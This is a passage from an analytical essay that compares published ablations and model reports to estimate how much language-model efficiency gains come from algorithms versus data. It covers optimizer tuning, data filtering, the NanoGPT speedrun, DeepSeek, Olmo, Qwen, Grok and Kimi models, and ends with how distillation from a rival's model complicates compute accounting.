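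Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. It breaks down as follows:

- The switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer contributes a factor of 352.
- Correcting the rule for balancing model size against training text contributes 3.7. This comes from a calculation, and it assumes that labs had followed the mistaken rule.
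- All the scale-independent improvements contribute 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that the researchers took from other papers.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. In the first version of the paper, according to MIT FutureTech, their share was 91% at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the total gain was over 20,000-fold.

The total is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 29 requires extending the LSTM's curve slightly beyond the data, and the factor of 352 requires extending it by several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs,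 so tuning LSTMs better might narrow the gap.

The regression's 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues list better data among the possible reasons for the difference, along with innovations they didn't test and errors in the exponents. The difference was smaller in the paper's first version, and some readers had concluded that better data must explain it. Fogelson replied that the paper doesn't claim this. Its multipliers are based on loss rather than performance on useful tasks, and its experiments all used one dataset.

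### When tuning looks like progress

A fair ablation has to tune both versions equally well. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Many of the papers making these claims had run AdamW at a poor learning rate. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe doubled AdamW's speed on a model of 100 million parameters.

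The best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Comparing optimizers before training finished could also rank them wrongly, because their loss curves sometimes crossed late in training as the learning rate fell.

But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found no such decline. With the learning rate and a related setting adjusted to each model's size by a fixed rule, three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. So an optimizer's multiplier may seem to depend on scale only because researchers tuned the optimizer less carefully on larger models.

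Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi series, with a version of Muon, one of the optimizers in both studies. If Muon's efficiency advantage stays at 1.4 times, it saves a lab nearly 30% of its pretraining compute. If the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, Muon may save a frontier lab almost nothing. Neither study trained a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is far larger.

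### Changing only the data

Until 2024, it was hard to tell whether a new dataset was better or had been used to train a better model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public competition to distinguish these explanations. Participants select text from a 240-trillion-token archive of web pages, or add their own, and train a model with standard code and settings. The competition has five compute scales, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and the organizers ran 416 baseline experiments.

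Filtering made a large difference. The organizers used a small classifier to pick out high-quality pages, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, an academic exam, depending on the details of this filter. Datasets that did well on small models usually did well on larger ones too. Across ten methods of preparing data, results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million and 0.98 with results at 3 billion.

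The organizers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their best dataset. It scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the training compute. This comparison is weaker evidence about data than the competition's own experiments, because Meta's model also differed in other ways.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* took the same approach with over 500 models. Its method, which selects documents that resemble benchmark questions, had a multiplier of 1.8 over the DataComp-LM dataset and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

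The advantage also disappeared on 39 other benchmarks that the method hadn't targeted, where its model averaged 44.2, against 46.3 for a model trained on the DataComp-LM dataset. The same data would therefore have a multiplier above 1 on one set of tests and below 1 on another. Anyone who claims that one lab has better data than its rival needs to specify which tasks the data is better for.

Using the same training settings for every dataset can also favor some of them. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) acknowledges that it chose its settings in trials on two datasets and then used them for all the others, though they may suit those datasets less well. Retuning for each dataset might have given some more tuning than others, which would also have made the comparison uneven.

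### Does data quality matter less at scale?

The best amount of filtering depends on the compute available, so a filter that helps in a small test may be too strict for a large training run. In the experiments with benchmark-like documents, models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP did best when the training data was the top 3% of the text, and the fitted trend gives a best share of 30% for 10²³ FLOP.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a model with enough compute needs a filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, going through the same text many times. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best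 on the unfiltered sample. These larger models even benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled into random order.

This is partly because filters remove useful text along with the junk. The DataComp-LM dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A lab that filters this strictly has to repeat its data, and each repetition helps less than the last.

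Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire 240-trillion-token archive without a filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This suggests that a good filter becomes less valuable as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. An experiment on small models could therefore overstate the importance of data relative to algorithms. The result doesn't mean that today's labs should stop filtering, because 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

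### Data against algorithms

Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from China's Alibaba. By his account, it has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better because Alibaba used a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He also pointed out that two companies that supply training data to AI labs each had roughly $1 billion in revenue.

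Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence. To test the claim, he proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, using equal compute. He expected the data to matter more than the recipe.

Patel and Han ran an expanded version of this experiment in 2026. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and used these to train models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is heavily filtered from the whole web. Every run used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the score was an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks.

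At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better algorithms. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A statistical model that added one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

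Their multipliers suggest more overlap than this. If data and algorithms were fully independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han found that changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Assuming that they measured both multipliers from the 2019 baseline, the shares depend on which change comes first:

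| Order of changes | Gain from data | Gain from algorithms | Data's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Algorithms first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |

Data comes out ahead in both orders, but only barely in one. The 88% figure doesn't resolve this because it describes benchmark scores, not compute multipliers. It also rests on a single training run for each combination.

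Patel and Han could tune only the learning rate, and not thoroughly, so they think the error bars on their multipliers for algorithms are too narrow. They also caution that the results depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly ask multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The order might have been reversed on a programming test.

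They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. They argue that better algorithms helped mainly by making large training runs possible. For example, some methods keep training stable as models grow, and others reduce the memory that training requires. Such methods show little or no benefit in experiments with small models, although a frontier lab couldn't do without them.

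The public project nanochat provides a rough check, since it can train a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, some 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this 600-fold drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient software and 8× from better data. The data and algorithm factors resemble Patel and Han's, but they are guesses chosen to show that the essay's account could fit the total.

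### A race to a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants have to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight H100 chips. Because the data and hardware stay the same, the records show how much improvements in algorithms and software can speed up one task.

The starting time was 45 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first nine improvements, which reduced it to 7.8 minutes. Grouping them by type and multiplying the gains within each group gives the following speedups:

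| Type of change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.1× |
| Tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding | 1.4× |
| The Muon optimizer and refinements to it | 1.4× |
| Parallel computation, updated software and lower-precision numbers | 1.3× |
| Total | 5.8× |

Each change gets credit for what it added to the recipe at the time, so adding the changes in a different order could have produced different figures. The competition also measures training time, not the number of operations. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, which made training 9% faster without changing the model.

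The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that later lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds from another AI research project, 35 times as fast as the starting point.

A lab couldn't expect the same methods to train a large model 35 times as fast, because the speedrun rewards anything that works for one small model and one target, including settings that would be wrong at any other size. Some of the methods do transfer, such as Muon, which began in the speedrun, though its advantage at larger scales is still disputed.

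Later improvements have needed many experiments. Prime Intellect let two AI agents work for two weeks on a related contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They ran about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry.

### Ablations of post-training

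Public ablations of post-training are harder to interpret than those of pretraining. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) compared datasets for post-training a model that handles both images and text. The model's average score was 62.95 after training on a selected set of 141,000 examples, and about 60.1 after training on the full pool of 497,000. Choosing better examples seems to have more than made up for having fewer, but the model also trained for only a third as many steps on the smaller set, so the experiment changed both the data and the amount of training.

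The selected set was also the best result of a search. When the experimenters tried random changes to the dataset instead, the best score was slightly lower and the average was higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. If a lab reports only its best post-training recipe, the result may be partly due to luck.

*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) measured how large a difference between two fine-tuning recipes, with one training run each, has to be before it can be distinguished from luck. The threshold is nearly five times as high when the winning result came from a search as when the researchers chose the comparison in advance. In the paper's experiments, the order and grouping of the training examples usually made no detectable difference, but doubling the amount of new data for a skill did.

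None of this work gives a compute multiplier for the large-scale reinforcement learning that labs now use. The 3,360-fold total from Gundlach and colleagues excludes it, as do the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 from Patel and Han.

### Public ingredients and private ones

The largest gains in these experiments can't explain a gap between today's leading labs, because those labs all build their language models on the Transformer and the corrected rule for balancing model size and data has been public since 2022. The rest of the total gain reported by Gundlach and colleagues is a factor of 2.6 from scale-independent improvements, most of it from mixture of experts. A lab that neglected all of these improvements would be at a real disadvantage, but it could catch up by using published research.

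The earlier comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 implied that OpenAI's recipe was 11 or 12 times as efficient as xAI's. In Patel and Han's experiments, all public progress in data and algorithms from 2019 to 2025 produced about a 15-fold gain in efficiency. For public ingredients to explain the gap, xAI would have had to train Grok 4 with methods and data almost six years out of date. Either the compute estimates are far off, or most of the difference comes from something else, such as private data, post-training or methods that matter only at large scale.

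Differences in skill at using the same ingredients could also explain part of a gap. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), also by Millidge, argues that large training runs succeed only with careful engineering, and that much of this work goes into avoiding mistakes that small experiments don't reveal. The doubling that Wen and colleagues got from changing a single learning rate shows how much one badly chosen setting can hurt a recipe, though a leading lab probably wouldn't make that particular mistake.

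The ablations can't put an upper limit on how much a lab's private ingredients contribute. Labs pay experts to write examples and build practice environments that imitate real websites and software, and outsiders have no copies to test. The ablations also use far less compute than frontier training. The largest models in the study of benchmark-like data took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If a secret method's advantage grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, that advantage would be about 30 times as large at Grok 4's scale as in those models.

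## Comparing open-weight models with published recipes

Nobody outside the leading labs can afford to retrain a frontier model with one factor changed, but some labs publish enough about their large models for outsiders to compare them. An analyst picks two models whose training compute and recipe are public, checks that someone tested both in the same way, and lists every difference between them. If the model trained with less compute does as well as the other, its recipe is more efficient, and the listed differences should include the reason.

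Scores from different testers often aren't comparable, because they depend on the prompt, the number of worked examples and how the software extracts the answer. DeepSeek found that the scores of one of its older models shifted slightly when it changed its testing software. A bigger problem is that the two recipes differ in several ways, and nobody trains models with only some of those differences. The comparison therefore gives one multiplier for the whole recipe, without showing how much each difference contributes.

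### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 took 11 to 12 times less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because it uses far fewer parameters on each token.

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek compared the two base models on 32 benchmarks with the same software and settings. One benchmark, the Pile, measures how well a model predicts varied text, in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. On the other 31, DeepSeek treats a difference of 0.3 points or less as a tie. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on 20, Llama scored higher on 5, and they tied on 6. The table shows some of the results, including those for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which was in the same comparison.

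| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The Pile (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic exam) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
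| RACE-High (reading) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama on all nine tests of code and mathematics. The tests on which Llama scored higher were mostly of reading comprehension and common sense, and Llama also predicted text in the Pile about 1% better. DeepSeek's compute multiplier over Meta is therefore a little under 11 for predicting general text and well above 11 for mathematics.

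DeepSeek's report offers several possible causes, but it tests only some of them.

| Ingredient | Main benefit | Evidence in the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer operations per token | Refers to earlier work |
| Load balancing among experts | Better scores for the same compute | Ablation at two sizes |
| Multi-token prediction | Better scores for the same compute | Ablation at two sizes |
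| Compressed attention | Less memory when serving users | Refers to earlier work |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Faster operations | Ablation at two sizes |
| Pretraining data | Better scores for the same compute | Assertion only |
| Post-training on a reasoning model's answers | Better scores for the chat model | Ablation on an older model |

Mixture of experts is probably the largest single cause. It gives DeepSeek-V3 more total parameters than Llama (671 billion) but uses far fewer on each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the design contributes a factor of 2, which would leave a factor of almost 6 for everything else. DeepSeek's version, which chooses 8 of 256 small experts in each layer, may contribute more.

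Qwen2.5 helps separate the effect of model design from the effect of data. It is a dense model like Llama and used about a fifth of Llama's training compute, yet it did better on MMLU-Pro, MATH and the Chinese exams. Mixture of experts can't explain that, so DeepSeek-V3 probably didn't need it to beat Llama on those tests either. Training data with more mathematics, exam-style text and Chinese is a likelier explanation. Qwen2.5 did much worse than Llama and DeepSeek-V3 on the Pile and TriviaQA, which suggests that its efficiency extended to fewer kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on those two, possibly because it has more total parameters.

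DeepSeek tested two ingredients for their effect on the base model. Both effects were modest, and neither could account for much of an elevenfold difference. With multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. In the larger of two trials, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 but lowered MMLU from 67.5 to 66.6 and barely changed the Pile result. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and DeepSeek reports one model for each condition. The new load-balancing method, which spreads tokens evenly among the experts without adding a penalty to the training objective, improved the Pile result by 0.6%.

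DeepSeek describes its data only in outline. It increased the share of mathematics and code, added more languages and removed more duplicates, but published no experiment that isolates the effect of these changes. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and larger scale, and says the architecture hardly changed.

Post-training affects only the chat versions. DeepSeek trained V3 on solutions generated with an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. When it tried this on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, the score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the average answer doubled in length. On the same test, V3's chat version scored 90.2 and Llama's scored 73.8. If V3 gained as much as V2.5 did, R1's solutions account for about half of V3's lead. DeepSeek puts post-training at 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total for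 V3, but that excludes the chip-hours used to train R1.

The chat versions' MMLU-Pro scores were much closer than the base models', at 75.9 and 73.3. Llama may not have had much training on exam-style questions until post-training, which would fit the findings of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The two tests also differed, because the base models only had to assign a probability to each answer.

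### Fewer operations or cheaper ones

DeepSeek-V3's widely cited cost of $5.6 million covers the official training run but excludes earlier research and experiments. A lab can reduce its training cost by performing fewer operations or by paying less for each one, but only the reduction in operations counts toward the compute multiplier.

Meta reported 11.6 times as many chip-hours for Llama as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and Llama took 11.5 times as many operations. Both labs therefore got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours almost entirely because it performed fewer operations.

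This is surprising, because much of DeepSeek's report is about making operations more efficient. For example, it used 8-bit arithmetic, which kept the loss within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training in trials on two smaller models. DeepSeek also wrote its own software for moving data between chips.

DeepSeek needed these savings to offset a disadvantage of mixture of experts, which is that tokens have to travel between experts on different chips. DeepSeek's H800s also have slower connections than Meta's H100s. By DeepSeek's account, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so it used a scheduling method called DualPipe to do both at once. Without DualPipe, the chips might have spent half their time waiting, and an elevenfold saving in operations would have become a five- or sixfold saving in chip-hours. Small ablations that count only FLOP miss this kind of dependence between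 architecture and scheduling.

Getting more operations out of the same chips is unlikely to explain a large gap between any two competent labs. Published hardware utilization for large runs was 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 55% for ByteDance's MegaScale in 2024, so the highest figure is less than twice the lowest.

### Olmo 3 and Qwen3

DeepSeek and Meta released their models but kept their training data private. The research institute Ai2 released nearly everything for its Olmo 3 models, including the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which trained on about six times as much text.

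The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models both have 32 billion parameters and similar architectures, so the ratio of their pretraining compute is about six, like the ratio of their training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) gives 36 trillion training tokens for the smaller Qwen3 models. At this size, training on that many tokens would take 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for Olmo 3.

In Ai2's tests, the updated Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 on 7 of 16 benchmarks. It scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) and much higher on IFBench, a test of following instructions (68.1 to 37.3), but lower on the science questions in GPQA (57.5 to 67.3) and on competitive programming (83.3 to 90.2). Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap with Qwen3, which describes these results better than Epoch AI's statement that Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size on multiple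 benchmarks. Olmo's recipe is more efficient, but by less than a factor of six on the tests where it still trails.

The sixfold ratio also leaves out post-training. Ai2's main run took about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training, and Ai2 then did further reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1. Post-training used worked solutions written by other models, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

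A comparison with Ai2's previous model suggests how much post-training can matter. OLMo 2 32B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 49.2 on MATH and 4.6 on the 2024 mathematics competition. Olmo 3.1, with the same number of parameters, scored 96.2 and 80.6. Better pretraining may have helped, but such a large gain in mathematics probably came mostly from training the model to reason. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9.

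Ai2 had already attributed the efficiency of its earlier OLMo 2 models to data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the base models often matched or beat Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with less compute, and a special data mix used near the end of pretraining improved them significantly.

Because Ai2's data is public, anyone can check whether it contains test questions or use it to train a different architecture. Qwen3's data is secret, so nobody outside Alibaba can train Olmo's architecture on it. With two fully open models, an outside group with enough chips could train each architecture on the other's data and measure how much of the difference in scores comes from the data. Ai2's comparison includes one candidate to pair with Olmo, K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, which has 70 billion parameters and scores close to Olmo 3.1 on many of the tests.

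### Gopher and the Pile

DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 are an older case in which data seems to matter more than algorithms. They used roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. DeepMind published Gopher's recipe but never released its weights. Each of the three families uses one recipe at several sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single model that happened to score well.

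Gopher has no obvious algorithmic advantage. All three families are Transformers, and Gopher is the oldest. DeepMind trained it before the 2022 correction to the rule for balancing model size against training text. The corrected rule is 20 tokens per parameter. According to the compute tables in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the smallest Gopher model had about 720 and the largest had 1.2. Cerebras-GPT followed the corrected rule, so Gopher's lead would have been even larger if DeepMind had known the rule too.

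The training data differed much more. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile. DeepMind used its own collection, MassiveText, which includes 2.7 terabytes of news and text from 4 million books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training data. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia came from different organizations and used different settings, but they fell short by a similar amount, which also suggests that the data was responsible.

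But DeepMind may have been better at training models in ways that its paper doesn't reveal. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a widely copied recipe by changing one learning rate, and a few such differences would multiply to a factor of ten. The result also comes from a single benchmark, HellaSwag. The gain from better data varied widely between tests in the experiments with benchmark-like documents, so a tenfold gain on HellaSwag could be much smaller overall. Training a model on MassiveText with Pythia's recipe would settle the question, but DeepMind hasn't released the dataset.

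### Grok as a compute-heavy case

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 appear to be inefficient in the way that DeepSeek-V3 is efficient. Epoch AI calls both "probably also inefficient for their size" and guesses that the same is true of Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. It brings them up to explain why the best American and Chinese models aren't always the ones with the most training compute.

The method requires known training compute, however, and Grok's is an outside estimate. The estimate for Grok 4 is about five times the one for GPT-5, which performed about as well. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the real ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 45. Grok 4 is probably less efficient than GPT-5, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

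If the estimates are roughly right, xAI used compute to make up for a weaker recipe. That may have been a sensible choice for a company that started late and had plenty of chips. It also means that a lab's position near the frontier is weak evidence of the quality of its methods.

### The open-weight models of 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot published technical reports on their large 2026 models. The compute figures below come from the standard formula and cover pretraining only.

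| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | Undisclosed | Unknown |

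*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the base version of V4-Flash with that of V3.2, a successor to V3 with the same number of parameters. V4-Flash won 17 of 24 tests, lost 6 and tied 1, although it has only about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek presents this as a gain in efficiency. But V4-Flash trained on more than twice as much text as V3, which offset most of the reduction in compute from its smaller size. Training it therefore took only about a quarter less compute than training V3, though running it takes much less.

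DeepSeek credits the improvement to architecture, data quality and training methods together, without saying how much each contributed. The architecture's new form of attention cuts V4-Flash's operations per token to 10% of V3.2's for a million-token input. This reduces the compute needed for long documents and long chains of reasoning, but it matters less in pretraining, which DeepSeek began with passages of only 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek also switched to the Muon optimizer.

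Some of the other changes kept the training run from failing. DeepSeek found two techniques that prevented sudden jumps in the loss, though it says it doesn't fully understand why they work. One chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and slows training by about 20% while it is on, so by the usual definition its compute multiplier is below 1. But without such techniques, DeepSeek might not have been able to train a model of this size.

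Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, thanks to a new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), published under Moonshot's Chinese name, 月之暗面, explains that this means about 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute when each recipe makes the best use of its budget. This figure is a compute multiplier, but it combines the gains from architecture, training and data, and it compares K3 only with Moonshot's own earlier model.

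Outsiders can check Kimi K3's architecture because they have the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined its configuration file and found that 69 of its 93 layers use a kind of attention whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. But outsiders can't tell from the weights how Moonshot trained K3. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pretraining") notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens, chips or chip-hours. K3's pretraining would have taken 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 50 trillion. So even though its weights and a 47-page report are public, K3 can't be one of the two models in a proper comparison.

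Post-training is harder still to compare. 许 (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* ("Beyond a million tokens, Kimi K3 learns to 'pause'") that Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes (isolated practice computers) with 1.5 million different software setups while training and testing K3. Moonshot released the system that runs the sandboxes but not the training data, the reward models or the complete training pipeline. No formula converts 51 million sandboxes into FLOP or a compute multiplier. Epoch AI finds that public data on post-training compute across all labs is too limited to estimate even a trend.

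The techniques that DeepSeek-V3 made famous recur in 2026. Both labs use mixture of experts and activate an even smaller share of the parameters than DeepSeek-V3 does, and both have found forms of attention that need less compute. Both also credit their data for their models' performance, again without publishing an experiment that would show its value.

This pattern partly reflects what labs have reason to publish. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, so a lab gives away little by explaining it and gets credit for the invention. A good dataset stays secret as long as the lab doesn't describe it. Published ablations therefore make the case for algorithms look stronger than the case for data, regardless of which matters more. Labs also tend to report the ideas that worked, and they test them on a small scale. The larger trial of multi-token prediction took about 7 × 10²²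 FLOP, or 2% of what DeepSeek used for V3.

### The gap with closed models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026, by Raschka's measure. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

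Other measures give a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on cybersecurity test scores, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla estimate for its four-month figure. DeepSeek put its own V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap over time, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models.

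The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lag of 93 days would be about 4 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had both scored 166, just behind the leaders. A 4-point gap is small enough that the choice of benchmarks can change it considerably.

Dividing this gap into causes would require knowing as much about the closed model as about the open one. Raschka's comparison nearly provides a useful pair, since Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. When two models have equal scores, the ratio of their training compute shows which recipe is more efficient. The table gives three invented possibilities, all consistent with the scores.

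| Kimi K3.1 Pro's compute | Claude Fable 5.1's compute | Efficiency of Anthropic's recipe relative to Moonshot's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2× |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1× |
| 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2× |

Even with both compute figures, an outsider couldn't list the differences between the recipes, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture or training data. The recipes may not be independent either. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, some of the efficiency that would be credited to Moonshot in the table came from work that Anthropic had already paid for.

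## When the data came from a rival's model

If a lab trains on a stronger rival's answers, estimates of its training compute leave out the compute the rival used to make those answers good, so the lab's compute multiplier includes all the compute it saved by using them. The lab's methods may then look better than the rival's even if the lab could not have built its model without the rival.

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the original 2015 technique, a student model learned to match the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival can only imitate the text. Strictly speaking, that is training on synthetic data, but most people now call it distillation too.

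### How much of the teacher to count

Suppose a leading lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a follower matches it with 10²⁵ FLOP after adding 100 billion tokens of the leader's answers to its training data. (All these numbers are invented.) If the leader's model has 100 billion active parameters, generating those answers took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the follower's training compute. Training the model that wrote them took far more, and the follower's apparent efficiency depends on how much of that training compute the analyst counts.

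| Share of the leader's training compute counted | Compute behind the follower's model | Follower's efficiency relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10× |
| 10% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5× |
| 30% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5× |
| All | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9× |

An analyst estimating what a similar model would cost a third lab can reasonably count none of the leader's training compute, as long as the leader keeps selling access. Counting all of it is harder to justify, since the leader would have trained its model anyway and many followers can learn from it. To judge the follower's own methods, the analyst would need to know how much compute the follower would have used to reach the same score without the leader's answers, which only the follower could test. If the figure were 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the answers would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4 and the follower's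 own methods by a factor of 2.5.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen2.5

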